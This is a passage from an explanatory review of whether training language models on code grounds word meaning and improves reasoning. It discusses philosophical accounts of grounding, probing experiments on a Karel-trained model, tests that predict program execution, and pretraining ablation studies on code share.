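| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of what one of them said | Little, since nobody can question a file |
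| Epistemic | An expression and a store of facts | Some, such as documentation of what a function does |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the grounding problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another without explaining how the second came to be about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved. By this standard, a comment gains mostly relational grounding from the code beside it, and Goldberg's "form to meaning pairing" so far pairs one form with another.

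Logical words may be an exception. "And" and "or" don't refer to anything, so their meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other expressions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model that learned those relations from text might know all there is to know about such words. Code is full of `and`, `or` and `not`, and it uses them more strictly than people do in conversation, so it could be a good source for learning this small part of language.

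In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière set out two conditions for words that do refer. Some state inside the model must carry information about the thing, and training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the model succeed. They think the information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can refer to it because they learned about it from others.

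Their account extends to code. Programmers usually run their programs and fix what fails before publishing, so the published text carries indirect information about what the machine did. The selection condition is harder to meet. Their main argument that models can meet it relies on fine-tuning, in which developers train a model towards norms such as factual accuracy, so its success depends on facts about the world. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text could be enough in domains with strict formal rules. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the position on the board, because this helps it predict the next move. Programming languages also have strict rules, so a state that tracked the value of a variable might meet both conditions. Probes can test whether models have such states.

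If they do, the code has grounded words like "list" and "sorted" in execution. A reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature but understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they hold that a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind.

### Can a model mean anything without intentions?

A further objection is that the text a model produces has no literal meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only because of a speaker's intentions, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

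They support this with cases of ambiguity. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all expressions. A word like "boot" has different conventional meanings in British and Canadian English, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which convention applies.

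The best reply is that a speaker can defer to other people. Most people who talk about Aristotle never met him, but they can use his name because others used it before them. Philosophers such as Cappelen and Dever have suggested that language models refer in this way too. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that when a speaker defers, the meaning still depends on another person's intentions. If Sita overhears a sentence about a bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it was about, her report means whatever the original speaker meant. They think people rarely use ambiguous words in this deferential way.

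A chatbot's words, however, may quite often take their interpretation from the user's prompt. When a user asks how to oil a cricket bat and the model's answer mentions "the bat", the user's intention seems enough to settle which kind of bat is meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye leave room for this when they discuss the word "tall", because they set aside outputs whose interpretation comes from a user's prompt. Deference to the user is therefore a stronger reply than deference to everyone who ever wrote the word.

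The argument applies less to programs than to sentences. The interpreter determines whether the line `print(3/2)` prints 1, as in Python 2, or 1.5, as in Python 3, whatever the writer intended. A program written by a language model therefore has a definite effect whether or not the model meant anything by it. This is not true of the program's comments, which the interpreter ignores.

### What this implies for intent

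The claim that code grounded models in human intent requires only that training on code made them better at working out what people want, not that they have intentions of their own. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from data that go beyond form, but only to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. If commented code counts as such data, the meaning a model can learn from it is limited by what programmers put in their comments, which mostly describe what the code does.

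Merrill and colleagues conclude that their negative result would hold even if the values in their model were speakers' intents and an all-knowing oracle could compare them. Many requests contain something like the hidden `M`. A person who asks for a short letter has some maximum length in mind, and the letters she has accepted before don't reveal the exact limit. But an assistant that goes two lines over has still largely understood her, and it could also ask her for the limit. The theorem rules out only perfect emulation, whereas Goldberg wrote that he was happy with approximate understanding.

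Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately set communicative intent aside. On their account, code might ground the word "file" without teaching a model what anyone wants done with a file. Their argument about fine-tuning suggests that models could learn what people want more directly from RLHF, where people rank answers partly by how helpful they are. If that is right, more of the credit for grasping intent belongs to RLHF and less to code.

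Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that have no literal meaning. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for a function that finds the largest even number and receives one that works has what she asked for. But their view still challenges the claim about intent, because they follow Bender and Koller in holding that models can't interpret other people's communicative intentions, since text contains no information about what words refer to. For words that describe programs, researchers can test this by checking whether a model trained only on the text of programs has learned what they do when they run.

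## Do models trained on programs learn what the programs do?

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes the most direct test, which used a model trained on no English. Jin and Rinard trained it on programs in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Karel is simple enough that they could compute every state a program passes through and then look for those states inside the model.

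### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard kept five of Karel's commands. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` rotate it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. They left out loops and conditions, so each command produced exactly one new state.

For each training example, they generated a random program of six to ten commands and ran it on five random eight-by-eight grids. They wrote out each grid's state before and after the run as text, with one token per square, and put the program after the grids. They made 500,000 such examples and trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token. The grids act like a docstring in ordinary code, since they come before the program and specify what it should achieve.

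Suppose the robot faces east and the program is `move`, `move`, `turnRight`, `putMarker`, `move`, `turnLeft`. After the third command, the robot is two squares east of where it started and faces south. The training text includes only the first and last grids, so it doesn't show this state. In the last grid, the robot is two squares east and one south of where it started, and there is a marker on the square to its north.

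Jin and Rinard tested the model on 10,000 new sets of grids, counting a program as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. For the first half of training, about 10% of the model's programs were correct, and it often repeated the same program. In the next quarter, the programs became much more varied, but the share of correct ones rose only to 25%. By the end of the last quarter, it had reached 92.4%. *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), an earlier version of the work, also found that the correct programs were on average shorter than those in the training data, so the model wasn't just reproducing programs it had memorized.

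### Looking for the robot inside the model

To find out whether the model tracked the robot, Jin and Rinard trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict facts from a model's internal activations. After each command the model wrote, they ran the unfinished program and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained the probes to predict these three facts from the model's activations at that moment. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracy on the three facts.

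The experiment used three kinds of probe. The simplest is linear and can only weight the activations and add them up. The other two are small neural networks with one and two layers. By the end of training, the three probes scored 63.2%, 79.1% and 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the scores rose together with the share of correct programs, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). This correlation is strong, but any two quantities that both improve during training will correlate to some extent.

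Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be one or two commands later, before the model had written those commands. They compared the probes with a rule that is given the robot's exact current state and assumes it won't change. The two-layer probe beat this rule when predicting two commands ahead, by 77.3% to 75.6%, but didn't beat it when predicting one ahead. The other probes did worse than the rule in both cases. The rule had an advantage, since no probe could recover the current state perfectly, but the results are still weak evidence for Jin and Rinard's suggestion that the model encodes what it "intends" to write. Even if it does, that would be a plan for its own output, not a grasp of anyone else's intent.

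A more serious worry is that the probe, rather than the model, might be working out the robot's position. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn to compute the position from these. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model's programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, they gave all five commands different meanings, so that `turnRight`, for example, moved the robot forward. They then recomputed where the robot would have gone and trained new probes to find these positions in the old activations. If the activations held only the starting grids and the list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the originals, because the list is equally useful under any set of meanings.

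| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, including when Jin and Rinard tested past and future states. The table also shows that the original scores overstate what the model had learned. The two-layer probe reached 76.1% with meanings the model had never trained on, so the probe itself must have done a lot of the computation. The evidence is therefore the gap between the original and new scores, which is sometimes small. The smallest gap, 1.7 points, is for the exchange of left and right, where one would expect little difference anyway. The exchange mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a powerful probe that can read the real position can convert it to the mirrored one.

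So the model had learned something about what the commands do, not just the order they tend to come in. The correlation with correct programs suggests that tracking the robot also helped the model succeed, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding requires. A stronger test would edit the model's internal record of the robot and check whether the output changes to match. Jin and Rinard note that other researchers did this with a model trained on records of the board game Othello, and that its next moves fitted the edited board.

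The experiment supports Goldberg only indirectly. Each training example included the results of five real runs, and the model learned from them without the special equipment that Bender and Koller thought a learner would need to interpret unit tests. This counts against them on that point, but it is evidence for learning from programs together with their outputs. It doesn't show that a model could learn the same thing from programs and English comments alone. The language in the experiment was also much simpler than Python, with five commands and no loops.

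### Functions that trade names

Experiments with real programming languages at first gave a much less favourable picture. In Python, a programmer can reassign the names of built-in functions. Normally, `len` counts the items in a list and `sum` adds them up. The first line of this invented example exchanges the two:

```
len, sum = sum, len
def average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of a list."""
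```

The function should now continue with `return len(numbers) / sum(numbers)`, which looks wrong without the first line. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 problems of this kind from real functions with docstrings. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the correct body and to the usual one, which was now wrong. Every model they tested this way, including GPT-3 and Codex, gave the wrong body the higher probability every time. Among the GPT-3 models and Meta's OPT models, the margin tended to be greater for larger models.

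Predicting the usual body may have been right, in a sense, because the models were trained to predict what programmers write, and programmers almost never swap built-in functions. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked for the correct one. Anthropic's Claude models chose it 10 to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose it less than 4% of the time.

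Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow, mostly lexical correlations. This is a problem for Goldberg's argument because every function had a docstring. A model that has learned to connect "mean" with the names `sum` and `len`, rather than with adding and counting, will produce the wrong code from the docstring when the names change.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of eleven newer models. Each model received a program in a small version of the language C, along with formal rules defining what every symbol does, and had to give the final values of the variables. Some versions of the rules swapped familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction. Others replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data. With the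 normal rules, the best accuracy was about 90%. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the meanings changed and the programs became more complex, so the changed meanings don't explain the whole drop. When the models had to list every step of a run, the best score was 35%.

Even so, a model can fail at swapped meanings and still know the normal ones. If it keeps adding when the prompt says that `+` means subtraction, it may have learned very well that `+` adds but fail to set this aside when told to. Swap tests alone therefore can't show whether a model knows what ordinary programs do. Testing that requires having it predict their output.

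### Predicting what a program outputs

CRUXEval, the standard test of this kind, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model gets a function and an input and has to predict the output without running the code. The best models now get most of these right, so *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test built from 371 longer programs, most of them solutions to programming contests.

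Each program ran on two inputs, one that produced a short run and one that produced a longer run. In one case, a loop repeats 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. For the long run, the models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through the loop and just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" means that a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

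| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

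A model that got 93% of these outputs right could hardly have relied on which words usually appear together. The programs come from public contests, so models may have trained on some of them, but the answers depend on the particular inputs. Because reasoning makes so much difference, it seems likely that the models know what individual lines do but can't combine many of them without writing down the steps. This inference is tentative because each company's reasoning setting works differently.

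Models still struggle with longer runs and harder programs. In 2,397 comparisons between a short and a long run of the same Python program, a model got only the short run right 528 times and only the long run right 147 times. The longer inputs also led to different branches and larger numbers, so length may not be the only cause. On one program, a routine from the Python library NetworkX, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other models answered none correctly. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) also found a substantial drop in performance on harder programs across ten models.

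Such scores measure what a model can work out on its own. In practice, a model with access to a Python interpreter can run the program.

### Training on the run itself

Models could have learned about execution partly from program outputs in their training data, as Goldberg suspected in 2023 that OpenAI's models had. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of programs running and are more detailed than outputs.

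A short function that adds up a list shows what a trace contains:

```
def total(numbers):
    t = 0
    for n in numbers:
        t = t + n
    return t
```

Calling `total([4, 7])` produces this trace:

| Line about to run | Variables before it runs |
|---|---|
| `t = 0` | numbers = [4, 7] |
| `for n in numbers:` | numbers = [4, 7], t = 0 |
| `t = t + n` | numbers = [4, 7], t = 0, n = 4 |
| `for n in numbers:` | numbers = [4, 7], t = 4, n = 4 |
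| `t = t + n` | numbers = [4, 7], t = 4, n = 7 |
| `for n in numbers:` | numbers = [4, 7], t = 11, n = 7 |
| `return t` | numbers = [4, 7], t = 11, n = 7 |

An ordinary file contains only the five lines of code, and a program–output pair adds only the return value, 11. A model trained on the trace has to predict each row from the code and the rows before it, so it trains directly on the intermediate states that Jin and Rinard used probes to look for.

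Meta's team traced more than 120 million Python functions on software-generated inputs. After a first stage of general pretraining on 8 trillion tokens, they trained the model on these traces and on recordings of a coding agent at work. The model predicted the variables at each step of CRUXEval programs exactly right 96.9% of the time. Small errors accumulate over a run, and its final answers were right 87.7% of the time. When it reasoned in English instead, that rose to 94.3%, but it used more than twice as many tokens.

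*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that text strings accounted for 73% of the model's wrong answers on CRUXEval but only 46% of the outputs. When Rahmani chained five simple functions, the model made no mistakes with numbers, lists or other non-string data, but got only 25% of the string problems right. Rahmani attributes the string errors mainly to how text is split into tokens. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters split into different tokens, so the model may not find where to cut the string.

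Rahmani also tested long runs, with programs that repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed after 64 steps. Usually it had miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. It had evidently learned what the lines do but couldn't reliably keep its place in the program.

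A successor, *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, March 2026), trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and jump to a particular line. The model can predict the program's state at a chosen line without predicting every step before it. It can also work backwards and suggest inputs that would have produced a given result, although these may not be unique, since many different lists become the same list once sorted. The 32-billion-parameter model predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval outputs and 66.5% of inputs. A 1.8-billion-parameter version, trained from scratch, predicted 57.7% and 53.6%.

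### From execution to what people ask for

A model that can follow a program can predict what the program does, even if that isn't what anyone intended. Given `incr_list` mistyped with `i - 1`, it can predict that [1, 2, 3] becomes [0, 1, 2]. To recognize the mistake, it also has to understand the docstring. Traces don't directly help with that, because the docstring has no effect on the variables.

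Execution traces can help indirectly, by improving the model's understanding of the program that a comment describes. When "incremented by 1" appears above code whose effects a model can work out, the phrase is paired with an operation as well as with more symbols. Meta also linked traces to English more directly by having another language model rewrite them as descriptions, and kept 75 million of these for functions. But the descriptions report what happened in a run, while a request describes what someone wants to happen. Understanding execution therefore supports the claim about intent only in its weakest sense, where the intent is the function that the docstring describes.

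Meta's ablation experiments suggest that better knowledge of execution does not automatically make a model better at carrying out requests. The team trained versions of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on different data. Adding traces raised its score on predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, and on predicting inputs from 45.8% to 51.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model reads a real report of a software problem and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests, the score was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) likewise found that existing kinds of trace information did not improve code models' results, either when used in fine-tuning or when the models had more computation to spend on each problem.

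Other data did help the small model with software problems. Records of pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project, had already raised its score from 14.6% to 18.6%. Recordings of a coding agent at work then raised it from 18.4% to 22.1%. Programmers usually explain their pull requests, and many of the recordings began with a person's report of what was wrong, so this data connects code to what people want more closely than traces do. But it also resembles the test more closely. Either difference could explain the higher scores, and the experiment can't separate the two.

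## Does code in pretraining improve reasoning?

In December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot published *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay that tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities to their sources. They suggested that code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between two generations of OpenAI's models. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) summarises them as saying that code was a likely source of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. For example, a model asked for the price of three £2 pens and a £5 notebook would first write that the pens cost £6, and then add the £5.

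Fu and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they compared models that OpenAI had released:

| Model | How it differed |
|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 of 2020 |
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | Much more code in training, no instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning on top of code-davinci-002 |

The first two models were poor at step-by-step problems, and the last two were much better. Instruction tuning couldn't explain this, since text-davinci-001 was instruction-tuned and code-davinci-002 wasn't. The obvious remaining difference was training on code.

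But code was probably not the only difference between the original GPT-3 and code-davinci-002. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a reader's summary of the essay, warns that code-davinci-002 was very likely not built on the original GPT-3. If OpenAI started from a new base model, that model may also have been trained on more text, on newer text or for longer, any of which could have improved its reasoning. Isolating the effect of code would require a version of code-davinci-002 trained on the same text without code, which OpenAI didn't release.

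Later comparisons of released models have the same weakness, and their results conflict. Petty and colleagues cite one that found code made models better at generalizing about grammar from examples in a prompt, and another that found no benefit on tests borrowed from cognitive psychology. Researchers have to train the models themselves to find out what effect code has.

### Replacing text or adding to it

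Experiments on this question can either hold the total amount of training data fixed or let it grow when code is added. In a fixed-budget comparison, code replaces some of the text, so a model trained on 100 units of text is compared with one trained on 75 units of text and 25 of code. In an additive comparison, the second model is trained on all 100 units of text plus 25 of code.

Each design leaves a different explanation open. If the model with code does worse in a fixed-budget comparison, the cause may be the code itself or the loss of 25 units of text. If the model with code does better in an additive comparison, the code may have helped, but any 25 extra units might have done the same, because models usually improve with more training.

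Petty and colleagues used both designs, and dealt with the second problem by adding a control that trains on the same total amount of data, all of it text:

| Comparison | Without code | With code | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 100 text | 75 text + 25 code | Total training |
| Additive | 100 text | 100 text + 25 code | Amount of text |
| Additive, with control | 125 text | 100 text + 25 code | Total training |

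The last row is a fixed-budget comparison with a larger budget. Which design is more useful depends on the developer's decision. A developer with a set amount of computation has to give up text to include code. But Petty and colleagues point out that developers who want a better programming model often just add code to the text they already have.

### An additive comparison with too few controls

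Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, ran an additive comparison without a text-only control. They compared PanGu, a Chinese language model that other researchers had trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, with a model they trained on a similar 100 gigabytes of text and about 50 gigabytes of Python. Both models had 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers paired each question with each possible answer and counted the pair that a model predicted best as its choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those of a larger text-only PanGu model.

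| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| School science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |

The model with code beat the text-only model of the same size on every test, and Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining can significantly enhance general reasoning. The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. The three logic scores are exactly what 8, 9 and 10 correct answers out of 22 would give, so the gain in logic is probably a single question. In science the gain is about a tenth of a point. The tests also seem insensitive to ability at this level, since a text-only model five times as large did no better in law and slightly worse in science.

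The gain in analogies, nearly four points, is harder to dismiss, but it may not come from code. Petty and colleagues calculate that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens, nearly 60% more than the text-only models' 26.5 billion or so. The models also differed in some details of their architecture and training, and the model with code had a vocabulary of 130,044 tokens, compared with 40,000 for the others.

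The advantage didn't clearly last through further training either. Ma and colleagues then tuned both 2.6-billion-parameter models on the same mixture of text and code instructions. After tuning, the model with code in its pretraining was a point ahead in law, level in logic, and about a point and a half behind in both science and analogies.

### How much code is best

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, controlled the amount of training much more carefully. They trained 64 models, most with 470 million parameters. To test how much code to include, they trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% code. The rest was text, with GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange removed.

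The model trained on 25% code did best on the reasoning tests, averaging 3.4% higher than the model trained without code. That gain is relative and is probably less than two points, since a text-only model with twice as much training averaged 49.0 on the same tests. Performance held up with as much as 75% code and then fell sharply. The model trained entirely on code scored 18.3% below the one trained on none.

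Factual knowledge declined sooner. On two sets of trivia-style questions, the score fell by 3.4% when code made up 25% of the pretraining data, by 31% at 75% code and by 86% at 100%. One would expect this if models learn facts mainly from the text that code displaces.

The larger reasoning gain in the paper's abstract, 8.2%, comes from a different experiment about the order of training. Four models were each trained on 400 billion tokens, then on another 40 billion in a final stage called a cooldown, which emphasizes high-quality data. The cooldown contained 20% code for all four.

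| Training before the cooldown | Code share before the cooldown | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code, half text | 50% | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code, half text, then mostly text | 30% | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Code, then mostly text | 55% | 53.3 | 52.1 |

The 8.2% is the relative difference between scores of 49.0 and 53.0 before the cooldown. Order evidently matters, because the model trained on code first and text later scored higher at that point than the model trained on a mix throughout, although it had slightly more code in total. But the cooldown removed most of the advantage from code. The text-only model gained five points and overtook two of the three models with code, leaving the best of them only 0.8 points ahead.

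One explanation is that much of the improvement in reasoning comes from a small amount of good code late in training. Aryabumi and colleagues found some support for this. When they gave the third model in the table a cooldown without code, its reasoning score didn't improve. They don't report the same test for the text-only model, so we can't tell how much of its five-point gain came from the 8 billion tokens of code in its cooldown and how much from the other high-quality data.

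The eleven tests also cover only some kinds of reasoning. The models had to decide, for example, which of two methods would work for an everyday task, which sentence best continues a story, or what a pronoun refers to. The tests include no mathematics, and the models answered without examples in the prompt, so the scores provide little evidence about the step-by-step reasoning that interested Fu and colleagues.

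### Gains on formulas, losses on language

An average over eleven tests can hide opposite effects, and Petty and colleagues found many such effects. They trained models of 374 million parameters on English web text and files from GitHub. In the fixed-budget design, every model got 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90% were code. In the additive design, every model got 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to the same amount of code. They trained each model five times from different random starting points, then fitted a straight line for each task relating the score to the share of code.

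Code helped most clearly when the answer was a kind of formula. In one task, a model had to turn "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a notation like this one:

```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

The hard cases put a familiar piece of grammar in a new position. For example, models that had only seen phrases like "on the bed" attached to the object of a sentence had to handle one attached to the subject. On these cases, the fitted line for the fixed-budget design starts at 18.6% correct with no code and rises by 14.7 points by the time the data is all code. At a realistic share of 25% code, the gain is 3.7 points. In the additive design, the rise was 16.5 points. The text-only controls got slightly worse with more training, so the extra data can't explain the gain.

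The models trained on code were better at working out which word belonged in which role. The notation looks like code, so the improvement could have come from closing brackets correctly, but Petty and colleagues found that training on code made almost no difference to whether the brackets in each answer balanced.

Arithmetic improved too, especially with larger numbers. On five-digit multiple-choice problems, the line rose by 12.1 points in the fixed-budget design and 39.7 points in the additive one, although part of the larger rise may come from the extra training. In the fixed-budget design, performance peaked between 40% and 50% code and then tended to fall.

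Code lowered accuracy when the answer was an ordinary sentence. One task was to turn sentences such as "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into the passive voice. Like the hedgehog task, it mostly tests the ability to apply known grammar in new combinations. But accuracy fell by 41.6 points over the full range of the fixed-budget design, or about 10 points for 25% code. It fell by 26.3 points in the additive design, but code explains only part of that decline, because the text-only controls also fell by 19.3 points as training went on.

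Scores on general knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, fell in both designs. The drop in the additive design is more surprising, since those models had trained on as much text as the model without code. Petty and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less attuned to language when language makes up a smaller part of its training, even if the amount of language stays the same.

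One of Petty and colleagues' tasks comes close to testing whether a model understands intent. One speaker asks, "But aren't you afraid?", another replies, "Ma'am, sharks never attack anybody", and the model has to decide whether the reply means yes or no. Petty and colleagues list the task among those that code harmed, but the fitted change is only −1.3 points in one design and +0.6 in the other. The models got about 52% right whatever they trained on, and guessing would get about 50%. Models this small couldn't do the task, so the result provides no evidence about the effect of code.

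Petty and colleagues compared the fitted lines with what chance would produce across all the multiple-choice tasks they took from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. In the fixed-budget design, code significantly increased the spread between tasks and significantly raised the top quarter, but it had no significant effect on the average. Code made these models better at some tasks and worse at others, so the paper's later statement that code tends to improve performance overall needs qualifying.

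### Keeping track of objects

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested how well models track changes to objects, which programmers do constantly. A prompt describes what several boxes contain and then lists operations on them, such as moving an apple from box 1 to box 3. The model has to work out what a given box contains at the end. The task is in English, but as in Jin and Rinard's robot task, the answer depends on a state that changes with each step.

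Kim and colleagues compared released models with versions that the developers had trained further on large amounts of code. The versions with extra code did consistently better on boxes affected by at least one operation, both in the DeepSeek family and in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models of Meta's Llama 2 family. Code could help the largest Llama model only on these boxes, because the original was already about as good as possible on unchanged boxes.

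Smaller models gained little. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved mainly on boxes affected by one operation or none, and neither version did better than a random baseline once anything had changed. Google's 8-billion-parameter Gemma was similar, but it fell to the random baseline only after more than two operations. Code may therefore help with tracking only once a model has enough capacity to do some tracking.

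The versions with code had more training in total, and there was no control for this, so the gains may have come from the extra training rather than the code. But code is a more plausible cause here than in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, because the gains appeared mostly where something had changed, and following a program requires remembering which values have changed.

### A corpus in which code makes mathematics worse

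Zhao and colleagues challenged the idea that code improves reasoning. They sorted a 10-trillion-token corpus into seven domains: web pages, pure code, code-text mixtures, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They report training for 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step. Covering the whole corpus would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens each, so the models probably trained on a sample of it.

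In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained one model on all seven domains and another on the six other than pure code. They kept the total number of tokens the same by proportionally increasing the data from those six domains for the second model.

The model with pure code scored 14.38% lower on average in mathematics. It did about as well on GSM8K (+0.4%), a set of school word problems, but worse on MATH (−22.64%), a set of harder competition problems. The largest losses were on two other difficult tests, OlympiadBench (−47.16%) and Minerva-Math (−71.53%). It scored 2.11% and 2.39% lower on two tests of everyday reasoning that Aryabumi and colleagues also used.

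These percentages must be relative changes. A model could lose 71.53 points on Minerva-Math only if it scored more than 71 without code, and none of the models in the four other pairs for which Zhao and colleagues give raw scores got above 18.1. If the main model without code scored about as well on MATH as the best comparable model, a 22.64% loss would be seven or eight points.

The four other pairs tested whether the results hold for different kinds of model. Two were smaller versions of the main model, a mixture of experts that sends each token to a few of its 64 small networks, called experts. The other two were dense models, which use the whole network for every token.

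| Model | MATH500, with / without pure code | OlympiadBench, with / without | GSM8K, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 54.6 / 56.5 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 46.4 / 49.7 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 64.6 / 63.1 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 27.0 / 29.6 |

Pure code lowered the score on MATH500, a set of MATH problems, by 2.8 to 7.4 points in all four pairs, but all four models did better with pure code on OlympiadBench. Averaging all the mathematics tests listed for each model gives a loss of 0.9 to 2.1 points, or about 3 to 6%. (Zhao and colleagues report that the smallest model's overall score fell from 25.1 to 20.1, but this doesn't match that model's individual scores.) So the harm to mathematics looks real but considerably smaller than 14%, and whether code does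 most damage on the hardest problems depends on the model.

Part of the harm may also come from code displacing mathematical text. Models trained without pure code received more of everything else, including mathematics. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in an appendix, where they attribute the losses to the smaller budget left for mathematical data. The experiment therefore compares pure code with a bit more of everything else, and pure code mostly wasn't better for mathematics. It doesn't show that training on code would make a model worse at mathematics if the amount of mathematical text stayed the same.

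### What each study counted as code

The studies used the word "code" for different things:

| Study | What counted as code | What the model without code had in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Python files | Nothing |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Program files, partly with markup such as HTML and Markdown | More general text |
| Petty and colleagues | GitHub files, comments included | More web text, or nothing |
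| Kim and colleagues | Whatever the developers of each code model used | Nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | More of everything else, including mathematics and code-text mixtures |

Zhao and colleagues use the middle column to explain why their results differ from those of earlier studies. They argue that those studies counted a lot of explanatory writing as code, and that this writing produced the gains in reasoning. Markdown files, for example, are mostly prose with a few symbols for headings and lists. Notebooks and question-and-answer pages often describe a problem, work through it and then solve it with a few lines of code.

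The argument is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it, because they trained both models on the code-text mixtures. Their abstract nevertheless credits these mixtures, together with mixtures of mathematics and text, with the gains that others had attributed to code. The models did learn something from the mixtures. The 5-billion-parameter model trained without pure code still solved 25% of the programming problems in HumanEval, OpenAI's test for Codex, compared with 49% for the model with pure code. Whether the mixtures also improved its reasoning is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues never trained a model without them.

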